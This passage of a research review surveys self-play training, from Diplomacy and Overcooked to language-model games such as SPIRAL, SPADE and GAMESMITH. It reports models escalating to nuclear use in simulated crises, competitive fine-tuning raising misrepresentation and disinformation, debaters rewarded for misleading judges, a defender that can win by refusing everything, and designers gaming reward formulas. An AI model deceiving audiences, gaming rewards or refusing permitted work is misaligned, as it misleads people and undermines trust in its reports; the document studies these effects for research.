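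Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are deliberately artificial. He also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to GPT-5.2's change in behaviour. With only 21 games, the win rates are rough estimates. No people played the same game, so Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no great-power crisis has led to nuclear use. He also cites an earlier study that did include people, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

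The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in practice. It is better evidence that a model that shows restraint in one situation may not do so in another, because GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under the same general rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to scenarios about proliferation and arms control.

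Payne suggests that RLHF may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, though he says outsiders can't prove this. He also suggests that Cold War writing about usable tactical weapons may help explain why all three models used them. Having base models play the same game might help test both explanations, although it may be difficult to keep a base model on task for a whole crisis.

### Training a model to win over an audience

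All of these experiments measured models as their developers had released them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate whichever of its two messages most readers preferred, using the same loss as behaviour cloning. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments on the messages.

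This kind of selection can spread an unrequested habit. Suppose a model exaggerates in 10% of its pitches, and an exaggerated pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. Then 11.8% of the winning pitches are exaggerated, so a model that imitates the winners will exaggerate slightly more often than before.

The table shows results for training that included readers' comments. Win rates are against the untrained model, and the last two columns show how often GPT-4o judged a message to contain misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

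| Model and task | Win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a phone-style protective case for a watch as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour separately, and both also became more common. They call competitive success that comes with these harms "Moloch's bargain".

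The absolute increases are smaller than the relative ones suggest. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but from under 2%. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of pitches with misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points, so false claims can't explain most of the gain. People also chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain wasn't just a quirk of the simulated readers. This test doesn't show that people were drawn to the false claims in particular.

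Competition may not have caused all of the increase in false content. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share of messages with a given feature, yet disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. The counts are small, about 17 posts in 1,024 before training and 49 after, so chance may have played a part. Fine-tuning itself may also have made the model less careful. Qwen's sales pitches also suggest a cause other than competition, since misrepresentation rose in them with almost no gain in sales. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from selecting the winning ones.

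This training resembles self-play because the same model writes both competing messages. But the model writes each message without seeing the other, so it can't respond to its rival. El and Zou also trained on the collected winning messages in a single pass, so the model didn't face stronger opponents as it improved.

The larger difference is that the audience's preference decides the winner instead of the rules of a game, so a false claim that goes unnoticed can help a message win. The contest is zero-sum between the two messages, but a buyer who receives the wrong product also loses, and the training doesn't account for that loss. Training would reward accuracy more if a rival could point out false claims, or if buyers judged the product after receiving it.

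## Games with several players or human partners

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. The equilibria are also interchangeable, so if two training runs reach different equilibria, a player from one run can face a player from the other without either doing worse.

To see why, suppose strategies x and y form one equilibrium and x′ and y′ form another. Let u be the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to keep low. Because y is the second player's best response to x, switching to y′ can't lower the payoff. And because x′ is the first player's best response to y′, it earns at least as much there as x does:

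u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′)

Swapping the two equilibria gives the same inequalities in the other direction, so all these payoffs must be equal.

### Which side of the road

Both properties can fail when players need to cooperate. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each has to keep left or right.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
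| First driver keeps left | 1 each | −1 each |
| First driver keeps right | −1 each | 1 each |

Both players keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Suppose a self-play agent keeps left with probability q. Against a copy of itself, the agent earns 2q − 1 on average by keeping left and 1 − 2q by keeping right. If q starts at 51%, keeping left earns slightly more, so training makes it more likely, which increases its advantage until the agent always keeps left. If q starts at 49%, the agent ends up always keeping right.

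An agent that keeps left and an agent that keeps right each earn 1 when paired with a copy of themselves, but when they meet each other, they crash and get −1 each. Keeping left therefore doesn't guarantee the payoff of 1 that it earns at equilibrium, and strategies from the two equilibria don't work together. The most that any strategy can guarantee is an average of 0, by choosing a side at random. More training wouldn't help, because each agent already earns the maximum with its training partner. A recording of a few journeys would solve the problem, because an agent trained to imitate British drivers would keep left as they do.

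With three players, the problem can arise even in a zero-sum game. Suppose a garage owner gains 2 whenever the drivers crash and loses 2 whenever they pass safely. The three payoffs now always add up to zero, but the drivers still need to choose the same side.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives conditions under which self-play should do well against new opponents. Roughly, the game must be close to a set of separate two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

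Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this worked because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

Hanabi is at the other extreme. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Some self-play agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess. When agents from separate training runs played together in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), they scored barely above zero. The 2023 paper on multiplayer guarantees found the same problem in a tiny version of the game, where one player has only two signals to tell the others which action to take. Across 30 training runs, players settled on different meanings for the signals, and those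 whose meanings differed failed to coordinate.

### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested self-play agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns 20 points, which the cooks share.

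The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the data for each kitchen in half and trained a behaviour clone on each half. One clone served as the training partner for a reinforcement learning agent, called the human-aware agent here. The other clone took the place of a person in simulated tests.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test clone. They struggled even to match a plain imitation agent's performance with it. The human-aware agent did much better and came closer to the score of an agent that had trained with the test clone itself.

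In a study with 60 people, the human-aware agent outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think the advantage shrank because people worked out what the self-play agents were doing and adapted, which the clone couldn't do. The researchers excluded 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

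Some of the failures closely resembled the road example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for a person to serve soup from it while that person was busy filling the other. The human-aware agent used both pots and often adapted to the person's choice of route.

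Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for these results. Clones behave more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one may help by exposing an agent to more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because training with a small population of agents didn't solve the problem. But they suggested training a self-play agent in many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating.

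### Doing without human data

Researchers have since looked for ways to train agents for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first. One method, other-play, prevents an agent from relying on arbitrary labels. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) presents it as a simple extension of self-play. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but training randomly relabels the game for one of the two players in ways that leave the rules unchanged. The agent maximizes

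average over φ of u(π, φ(π))

where φ is a relabelling and φ(π) is the same policy acting in the relabelled game.

Suppose two friends want to meet but can't contact each other. They earn 1 if they meet at either of two identical cafés, 0.8 if they meet at a third café that is easy to tell apart, and 0 if they miss each other. Self-play agents from separate runs may each settle on a different one of the identical cafés and never meet. Under other-play, relabelling swaps the identical cafés half the time, so choosing one of them earns only 0.5 on average. Agents from all successful runs therefore choose the third café.

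However, other-play can't solve the road example. Swapping left and right for one driver half the time gives every strategy an average score of 0, so training doesn't favor either side. Nothing in the rules distinguishes left from right, so drivers can only learn the convention from other drivers.

At the start of each game of Hanabi, other-play shuffles the card colours that one player sees, so that agents can't give "red" a secret meaning. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that the resulting agents tend to hint at a card's number to show that it is playable, and that other-play had previously achieved the best zero-shot coordination score in the game. The original other-play study reports that its agents could also play with people. But developers have to tell the algorithm which relabellings leave the game unchanged, which may be difficult in less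 clearly structured tasks.

Fictitious co-play instead trains an agent with many different partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) first trained a population of self-play agents and saved copies of them at different stages of training, so the population included both skilled and clumsy partners. They then trained a new agent as a best response to the whole population. If some partners move clockwise and others counterclockwise, the new agent does best by watching its partner and adapting.

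In Overcooked, this agent scored significantly higher with new human partners than agents trained by self-play or with a human clone did, and people preferred playing with it. This shows that human data aren't always necessary for good cooperation. The result is weaker evidence that such data aren't useful, because a clone trained on a small number of games may be a poor model of people.

A population of self-play agents can also lack strategies that people use. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup, so every self-play partner learns to cook only onions. An agent trained with these partners may then spoil the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes, because it has never trained with a partner who makes tomato soup.

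Later methods try to make the partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents to follow conventions that work badly with one another, then trains a final agent that can handle all of them. In a study with 25 people, the final agent was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that adapts to its partner's strategy and found that it scored higher than two other agents in a study with 119 people.

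*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested Carroll and colleagues' suggestion of training a single self-play agent on many kitchens. The agent cooperated well with new partners, including people, in kitchens it had never seen, which challenges the view that self-play can't produce good partners. A habit that depends on one kitchen's layout is probably less useful across thousands of kitchens, so training favours more general behaviour.

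But agents trained in varied kitchens can still adopt arbitrary conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that some preferred to go clockwise around the ring-shaped kitchen and others counterclockwise. They therefore trained a new agent with six such agents as partners, using copies from early, middle and late in the partners' training. They also trained the new agent to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner's moves.

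In games with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored significantly higher than five others, including the fictitious co-play agent and the single agent trained on many kitchens. It had never seen either kitchen, while four of the others had trained on both. In simulated tests, removing the prediction task clearly reduced its performance, so varied partners and kitchens don't explain all of the improvement. The study didn't include an agent trained with a model of human play, so it doesn't show whether human data would have helped further. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that varied partners often aren't enough. They instead vary the game by blocking some of its situations during training.

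### Diplomacy without human games

Overcooked involves two players and a few simple actions. Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, is a much harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Two allies who both want to attack a province may fail because each expected the other to lead.

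In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used only self-play to train an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages. DORA works much like AlphaZero, but instead of using a tree search, it looks one turn ahead and approximates an equilibrium among promising orders. A double oracle step adds new orders to consider, since a player can have more than 10²⁰ legal choices in a turn.

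In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. An opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of games, so it was still exploitable. But its results against humans show that self-play without human data could learn the game's tactics to a superhuman level.

In tests of the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, combined a one-turn search with networks trained on human games.

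| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began self-play from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began self-play from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's copies easily beat a lone SearchBot, but DORA did worse than average among six SearchBots. The two DORA agents came from the same training method, yet each did badly among copies of the other, so a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the training runs probably reached different equilibria. DORA did better among six copies of DipNet, a weaker, human-like agent that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019, *No Press Diplomacy*) trained on more than 150,000 human games. DORA scored 22.8%, while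 SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

The agent that began from human games did much better among SearchBots, which suggests that a human starting point leads self-play towards an equilibrium closer to human play. But the starting point alone didn't keep self-play there. The researchers got their best results by never updating the network that suggested orders during the training games, and by stopping training early.

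### A penalty for leaving human conventions

A more direct solution is to penalize an agent throughout training for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this approach to train an agent called Diplodocus. Each player i maximizes

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected result, πᵢ is its policy and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. The anchor policy τᵢ is a behaviour clone of human players, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for departing from it. If the other players' policies stay the same, the best choice is

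π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected result of action a. A very large λ reproduces the clone, while a λ close to zero makes the agent choose whatever action has the highest expected result.

Magnetic mirror descent uses the same kind of penalty to prevent cycling, and AlphaStar's training used one mainly to help the agent explore. Diplodocus uses the penalty to choose among equilibria.

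In the road example, suppose the clone keeps left 99% of the time because the recorded drivers occasionally made mistakes. With λ = 1, the only stable result of self-play is to keep left about 99.9% of the time, so the agent keeps the human convention and makes fewer mistakes than the people it learned from. With λ = 0.1, always keeping right is practically stable again, because crashing into a copy is worse for the agent than the penalty. Self-play can therefore settle on the wrong convention if the weight is too small, and the agent copies human mistakes if it is too large.

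Diplodocus plans with several possible values of each player's weight λ rather than just one, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1 on most turns. Players with a high λ are modeled as following human habits closely, while those with a low λ mostly pursue the best result. Diplodocus chooses its own orders using the smallest of these values, so it can account for other players' human conventions without having to copy their weaker moves.

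The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Average score in 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% ± 4% |
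| BRBot | Best response to a human clone | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. DORA scored about average, despite having beaten top players in the two-player version. The margins in the table are one standard error, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

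The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot is clearer in games against a mixed population of other agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. BRBot trained in much the same way as the human-aware agent in Overcooked, with clones as its partners. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that such an agent learns to rely on blunders that the clone makes but real people usually don't.

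The researchers also measured how well each agent predicted moves in human games it hadn't trained on. DORA and an agent first trained to imitate people moved further from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting people well. Three expert players judged the agents' tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

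### Cicero and negotiation in English

In the full game of Diplomacy, players also send each other private messages. Self-play is even less suitable for learning to write these, because nothing in it would lead agents that invent their own language to arrive at English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues therefore built Cicero from a language model and a planning program that uses the same human-regularized approach as Diplodocus.

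Cicero's language model was trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games of Diplomacy. A separate planning program predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversation so far. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, for example, the model trained to imitate human players, which anchors these predictions, predicts that England will withdraw, but the program also calculates whether England would gain by breaking the promise. The program then chooses Cicero's orders and a set of actions to propose to its partner, and the language model writes a message that fits this plan. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

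Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online Diplomacy league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The opponents didn't know they were playing with an AI agent, and none of their messages during the games suggested they suspected it. Cicero's developers designed it to be largely honest with the player it was talking to by basing its messages on the orders it currently planned to give.

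Negotiation periods in the league lasted only five minutes, which probably made mistakes in Cicero's messages harder to notice. Cicero also didn't account for how a message might affect its relationship with another player later in the game. Only the complete system played in the league, so the league results don't show how much the human-regularized training contributed. The comparison between DORA and Diplodocus is better evidence of that.

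DORA learned to beat top players at two-player Diplomacy without human games, so those games were not essential for skill. Imitation alone produced little skill. An older agent that only imitated people scored 6% in the mixed population where Diplodocus scored 28–29%. In games with people, DORA lacked knowledge of which orders they would expect and support, and it couldn't learn this by playing copies of itself. Human games supply that knowledge, but only about the people who played them, so an agent that imitates one group can still fail with another whose conventions differ.

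## Self-play beyond board games: language models and robots

Developers have begun to train language models by self-play too. They usually hope that practice at games or self-made problems will improve a model's reasoning in mathematics and other subjects, or make it safer, and they care little about the games themselves. In some designs, one model plays both sides of a text game. In others, one copy of a model sets problems for another copy to solve, or an attacker competes with a defender. Not all of these contests are zero-sum, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games often don't apply.

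### One model on both sides of a text game

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently. A single model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is playing. Each turn, it writes its reasoning and then its move. At the end of the game, a program gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. Training makes the model more likely to produce the winner's text, including the reasoning, and less likely to produce the loser's.

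The negotiation game is zero-sum only because of its scoring rule. A real trade can leave both sides better off, but in this game the player who gains more wins, so a well-trained player should refuse a trade that helps both players if it helps the opponent more. Playing the game may teach a player to work out what a trade is worth, but it is poor practice for most business negotiations.

SPIRAL subtracts a baseline from the reward, using a running average of the results for each seat in each game. When the researchers removed this step, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters per turn to almost nothing, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The reward depends only on who wins, not directly on the reasoning that the researchers wanted to improve.

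In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, in which both players receive a point whenever either plays a card correctly. This part of the training is self-play but not adversarial. Even the competitive games aren't strictly zero-sum, because each player also earns a little for valid moves and short answers, so both can earn more by writing more briefly. Each player also loses 10 points for an invalid move.

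MARSHAL also assigns credit to individual turns. If the players in a Hanabi game score one point on turn 2 and another on turn 5, the actions on turn 1 get credit for both points, but those on turn 3 get credit only for the second. Training then subtracts the average credit for that player position. Per-turn credit gives the model more precise feedback than one result for the whole game, but it helps only in games that award points along the way, unlike tic-tac-toe, where the result comes at the end.

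### One copy sets problems and another solves them

A text game limits the model to situations that can arise under its rules. In proposer-solver training, one copy of the model invents problems and another tries to solve them. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, has a model write coding tasks and then solve them, while a program runs the code to check the answers.

The main difficulty is choosing a reward for the proposer. It can set impossible problems if it earns points when the solver fails, or trivial ones if it earns points when the solver succeeds. Some systems instead reward the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

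Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use hints. Their proposer, which they call the designer, writes a complete environment as a Python program that keeps track of a situation, responds to actions and gives out rewards. It also writes a hint, such as part of a solution. The solver tries the environment with and without the hint, and earns a reward for completing the task. The designer's reward is

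average score with the hint − average score without the hint

The table compares this with the two simpler rewards for three made-up environments.

| Environment | Score without hint | Score with hint | Reward for the solver's failure | Reward for the solver's success | SPADE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too hard | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

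Only SPADE gives the designer the highest reward for the environment from which the solver can learn most. Replacing an impossible environment with one that is slightly too hard raises both the designer's reward and the solver's, so the game isn't zero-sum.

The formula alone doesn't rule out useless environments. Suppose the designer asks the solver to guess a random eight-digit number, and the hint reveals the number. The solver almost always fails without the hint and succeeds with it, so the designer earns nearly the maximum reward, although the solver has nothing to learn. The designer also writes the code that checks the solver's answers. If that code contains a mistake, the solver may learn to exploit it, as a game-playing agent exploits an error in its simulator.

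A model may also struggle to set problems about things it doesn't know. SPADE therefore gives the designer a memory of earlier environments and documents from a large collection of text, similar to the text used to train language models. Liu and colleagues found both critical to its success. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best method that trained on a fixed set of environments. This supports adapting the tasks to the learner, though SPADE still depends heavily on text that people wrote.

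### Attackers, defenders and debaters

In a safety version of self-play, an attacker writes prompts meant to make a defender give a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. A judge, which may be another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. If the attacker gets +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the defender gets the opposite, the game is zero-sum.

But a defender can win this game every time by refusing all requests, including harmless ones. To prevent this, developers also have to reward helpful answers to ordinary questions, so the attacker's and defender's rewards no longer add up to zero. The attacker may also learn to write prompts that lead the judge to label a harmless answer as harmful. Training would then make the defender better at getting good ratings from the judge without making it safer.

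In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a word game with the same structure but a more reliable judge. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it during a conversation. The defender wins by identifying the word before saying it by accident. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the game is zero-sum. A program can check who won, whereas no program can reliably decide whether an answer in an open conversation is harmful.

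Ordinary self-play treats the opponent's policy as fixed during an update. Wang and colleagues add a term that estimates how one player's change will affect what the other learns next. They report that this improved performance in the word game, in a cooperative game where two players share one reward, and in games outside the training set.

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge chooses a winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone will recognize it once the opposing debater points it out. The contest is zero-sum between the debaters, but the winning answer can still be wrong.

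Suppose a debater has to defend a wrong answer, and the judge misses the error 30% of the time even after a good rebuttal. Admitting the error would lose every debate, while a misleading argument would win 30% of them, so training favours the misleading argument. As with the sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment, the training reward doesn't include the misled person's losses. Unlike the sales pitches, though, a debater's false claims can be pointed out by an opponent.

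Yuan and colleagues tested their trained models in an existing debate system, although they hadn't used debate for training. In one example, a model trained on tic-tac-toe learned that it was on the negative side and wrote that it should look for a different answer and convince the judge. They regard this as a sign that the model understood its role. The model's stated reason for disagreeing was its role, not a mistake in the first answer, which is why the judge matters so much. Accuracy in these debates still rose from 72.5% with the original model to 76.0% with one trained on all three games.

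### Fixed opponents and recorded games

The SPIRAL experiments compared live self-play with behaviour cloning on 25,000 recorded games. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated what Liu and colleagues call "expert" games by playing against itself, and the researchers kept the winning side's text. The table shows the average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Before game training | After imitating recorded games | After live self-play |
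|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Live self-play did better for all five models. This is fairly strong evidence that, at least in these games, a small model can gain more by playing than by copying a larger model's games. It is not evidence about training on human games or on recorded solutions to mathematics problems.

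Self-play also added only 1.4 to 2.0 points to the last two models in the table, which had already gone through post-training, compared with 8 to 10.5 points for the base models. Some of what the base models learned may therefore have been general habits that ordinary post-training also teaches, such as working through a problem before answering. Training only on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 34.0 to 43.4. Knowledge of such a simple game can hardly explain such a large improvement in mathematics and science.

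The researchers also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against random players failed. Against a fixed language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner improved at first and then levelled off, while the self-play model's reasoning scores kept rising for longer. By the end of training, the learner won 62.5% of its games against Gemini. The self-play model won about 51% against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier.

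The reasoning scores are better evidence that self-play helped than the win rates are. Liu and colleagues interpret the 62.5% win rate against a fixed opponent as a sign that the learner was exploiting that opponent, and the 51% against a recent copy of itself as a sign of continued learning. But a learner that was improving in general would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

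The MARSHAL experiments showed a similar pattern when they compared self-play with training against fixed expert opponents. The model trained against a fixed tic-tac-toe opponent played tic-tac-toe better than the self-play model, but it was worse at Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. The model trained against a fixed Kuhn poker opponent scored exactly zero in every other game. It seems to have lost the ability to give usable answers, rather than just learned a bad strategy. If so, the comparison shows that fixed-opponent training can fail badly, but it gives a poor estimate of how much an improving opponent helps.

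### How GAMESMITH creates and checks new games

SPIRAL and MARSHAL each used only three training games. For *GAMESMITH*, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 write more. As a designer, the model first describes a new game's rules in plain language. Then, as an engineer, it turns the rules into code. It can change only certain parts of one of three templates, which cover placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources. Those parts determine, for example, which moves are legal and who has won. Fixed code controls what each player sees and assigns the rewards, so a new game can't reward both players for the same win.

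In one of the new games, a player who completes a square in a single colour loses. In another, the hand with the higher middle card wins.

Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. Most of the checks therefore play a game twice with one deliberate change, keeping the moves and the random seed the same so that the cards and other chance events are otherwise identical. For example, one check replaces the opponent's hidden cards and confirms that the player still sees the same information. Another renames the pieces and confirms that the result stays the same. A third changes a rule and confirms that at least one result changes.

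Further checks confirm that games end, that the rewards add up to zero, and that a simple program that tries to win can play properly. Li and colleagues added the last check after a negotiation game had passed the earlier ones. Random players traded in that game, but every available trade made at least one side worse off, so players trying to win never traded and every game was a draw.

A second model, Qwen3-32B, then writes its own version of each game from the same rules, without seeing the first version. Li and colleagues run both versions through 60 playthroughs with the same seeds and moves, and reject the game if any result differs. They also reject a game that always gives the same results as one they have already accepted.

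To test these checks, the researchers planted 30 faults in the three original SPIRAL games, and the checks caught all of them. When the code declared the loser the winner, only the comparison with the second version revealed the fault. The other checks missed it because the rewards still added up to zero, the games ended, and renaming the pieces made no difference.

The comparison can't detect a misunderstanding that both models share, so the researchers also read the code of ten accepted games. Eight matched their rules exactly. One ended the game when a player had no legal move, a situation the rules didn't cover. The other rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

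GPT-5 proposed 80 games, 75 passed the replay checks, and 26 entered the final collection. The logs list a specific failed check for only ten rejections, so they don't explain most of this reduction. With the three SPIRAL games, the collection has 29 game families and 336 variants, which differ in their rules, size or labels.

### What live self-play added to a good dataset

Li and colleagues used these games in two stages. In the first, called distillation, Qwen3-32B played both sides, and a smaller model learned by behaviour cloning to reproduce the larger model's reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model played against itself and learned from the results. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average scores across 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of changing situations.

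| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model's moves without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating its play in the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Imitating its solutions to problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitating its play in all the games | 62.5 |
| Imitating its play in all the games, then live self-play | 64.9 |

The fixed dataset accounts for 17.0 points of the 19.4-point gain, and live self-play for the other 2.4. The larger model's solutions to ordinary problems alone would have given 15.3 points, without any games, so most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

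The first stage is self-play only in a loose sense. The larger model played both sides but didn't learn from the games, so neither side faced an improving opponent. The smaller model benefited from the larger model's reasoning rather than its moves. Training on the same games without the reasoning reduced the average score to 28.8, probably in part because the smaller model learned to answer without thinking.

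Games still compare well with ordinary problems as training data. To build the dataset of ordinary problems, Li and colleagues had to start from eight existing datasets with known answers and keep only the correct solutions. The games needed no human answers, and they led to higher scores in mathematics (45.7 against 40.6) even though 43% of the ordinary-problem dataset was competition mathematics. Games also did better on two of the three other models tested, by about 3 points. On the third, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems did better by 5.8 points, so the advantage of games depends on the model.

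The variety of games mattered more than the number recorded. With the same number of recorded games, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, the first 1,000 recorded games brought the average to 62.3, and adding more games from the same families raised it very little.

The benefit of live self-play also varied, adding 2.4, 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points to the four models. With SPIRAL's older method of calculating the update, live self-play added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base and slightly lowered the scores of two other models. That method keeps a running average for each variant and seat, which works badly when hundreds of variants each come up only a few times.

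GAMESMITH's method, CRAB, combines results from the current batch of games with a prediction based on similar games:

baseline = (K · batch average + κ · prediction) / (K + κ)

K is the number of other results from the same game and seat in the batch, and κ sets the weight of the prediction. Both are normally 4 in the main experiments. If the batch average is 0.5 and the prediction is −0.1, the baseline is 0.2. For each move, the method also subtracts half of an estimate, from −1 to 1, of how good the player's position is. With this baseline, if the player wins, a move's advantage is 0.4 if the position was good (0.8) and 1.2 if it was bad (−0.8).

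The template computes this estimate from the rules, for example by looking two moves ahead or playing random moves until the game ends. The improvement over SPIRAL's method may therefore come partly from this extra information about each position.

A live self-play run also took about 760 GPU-hours on average, compared with about 23 for a distillation run, not counting the computation used to train the larger model or generate its games. The self-play scores appear to come from the best point in each run and the distillation scores from the end, which would slightly favour self-play. Li and colleagues didn't test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics problems would have added more for the same computation.

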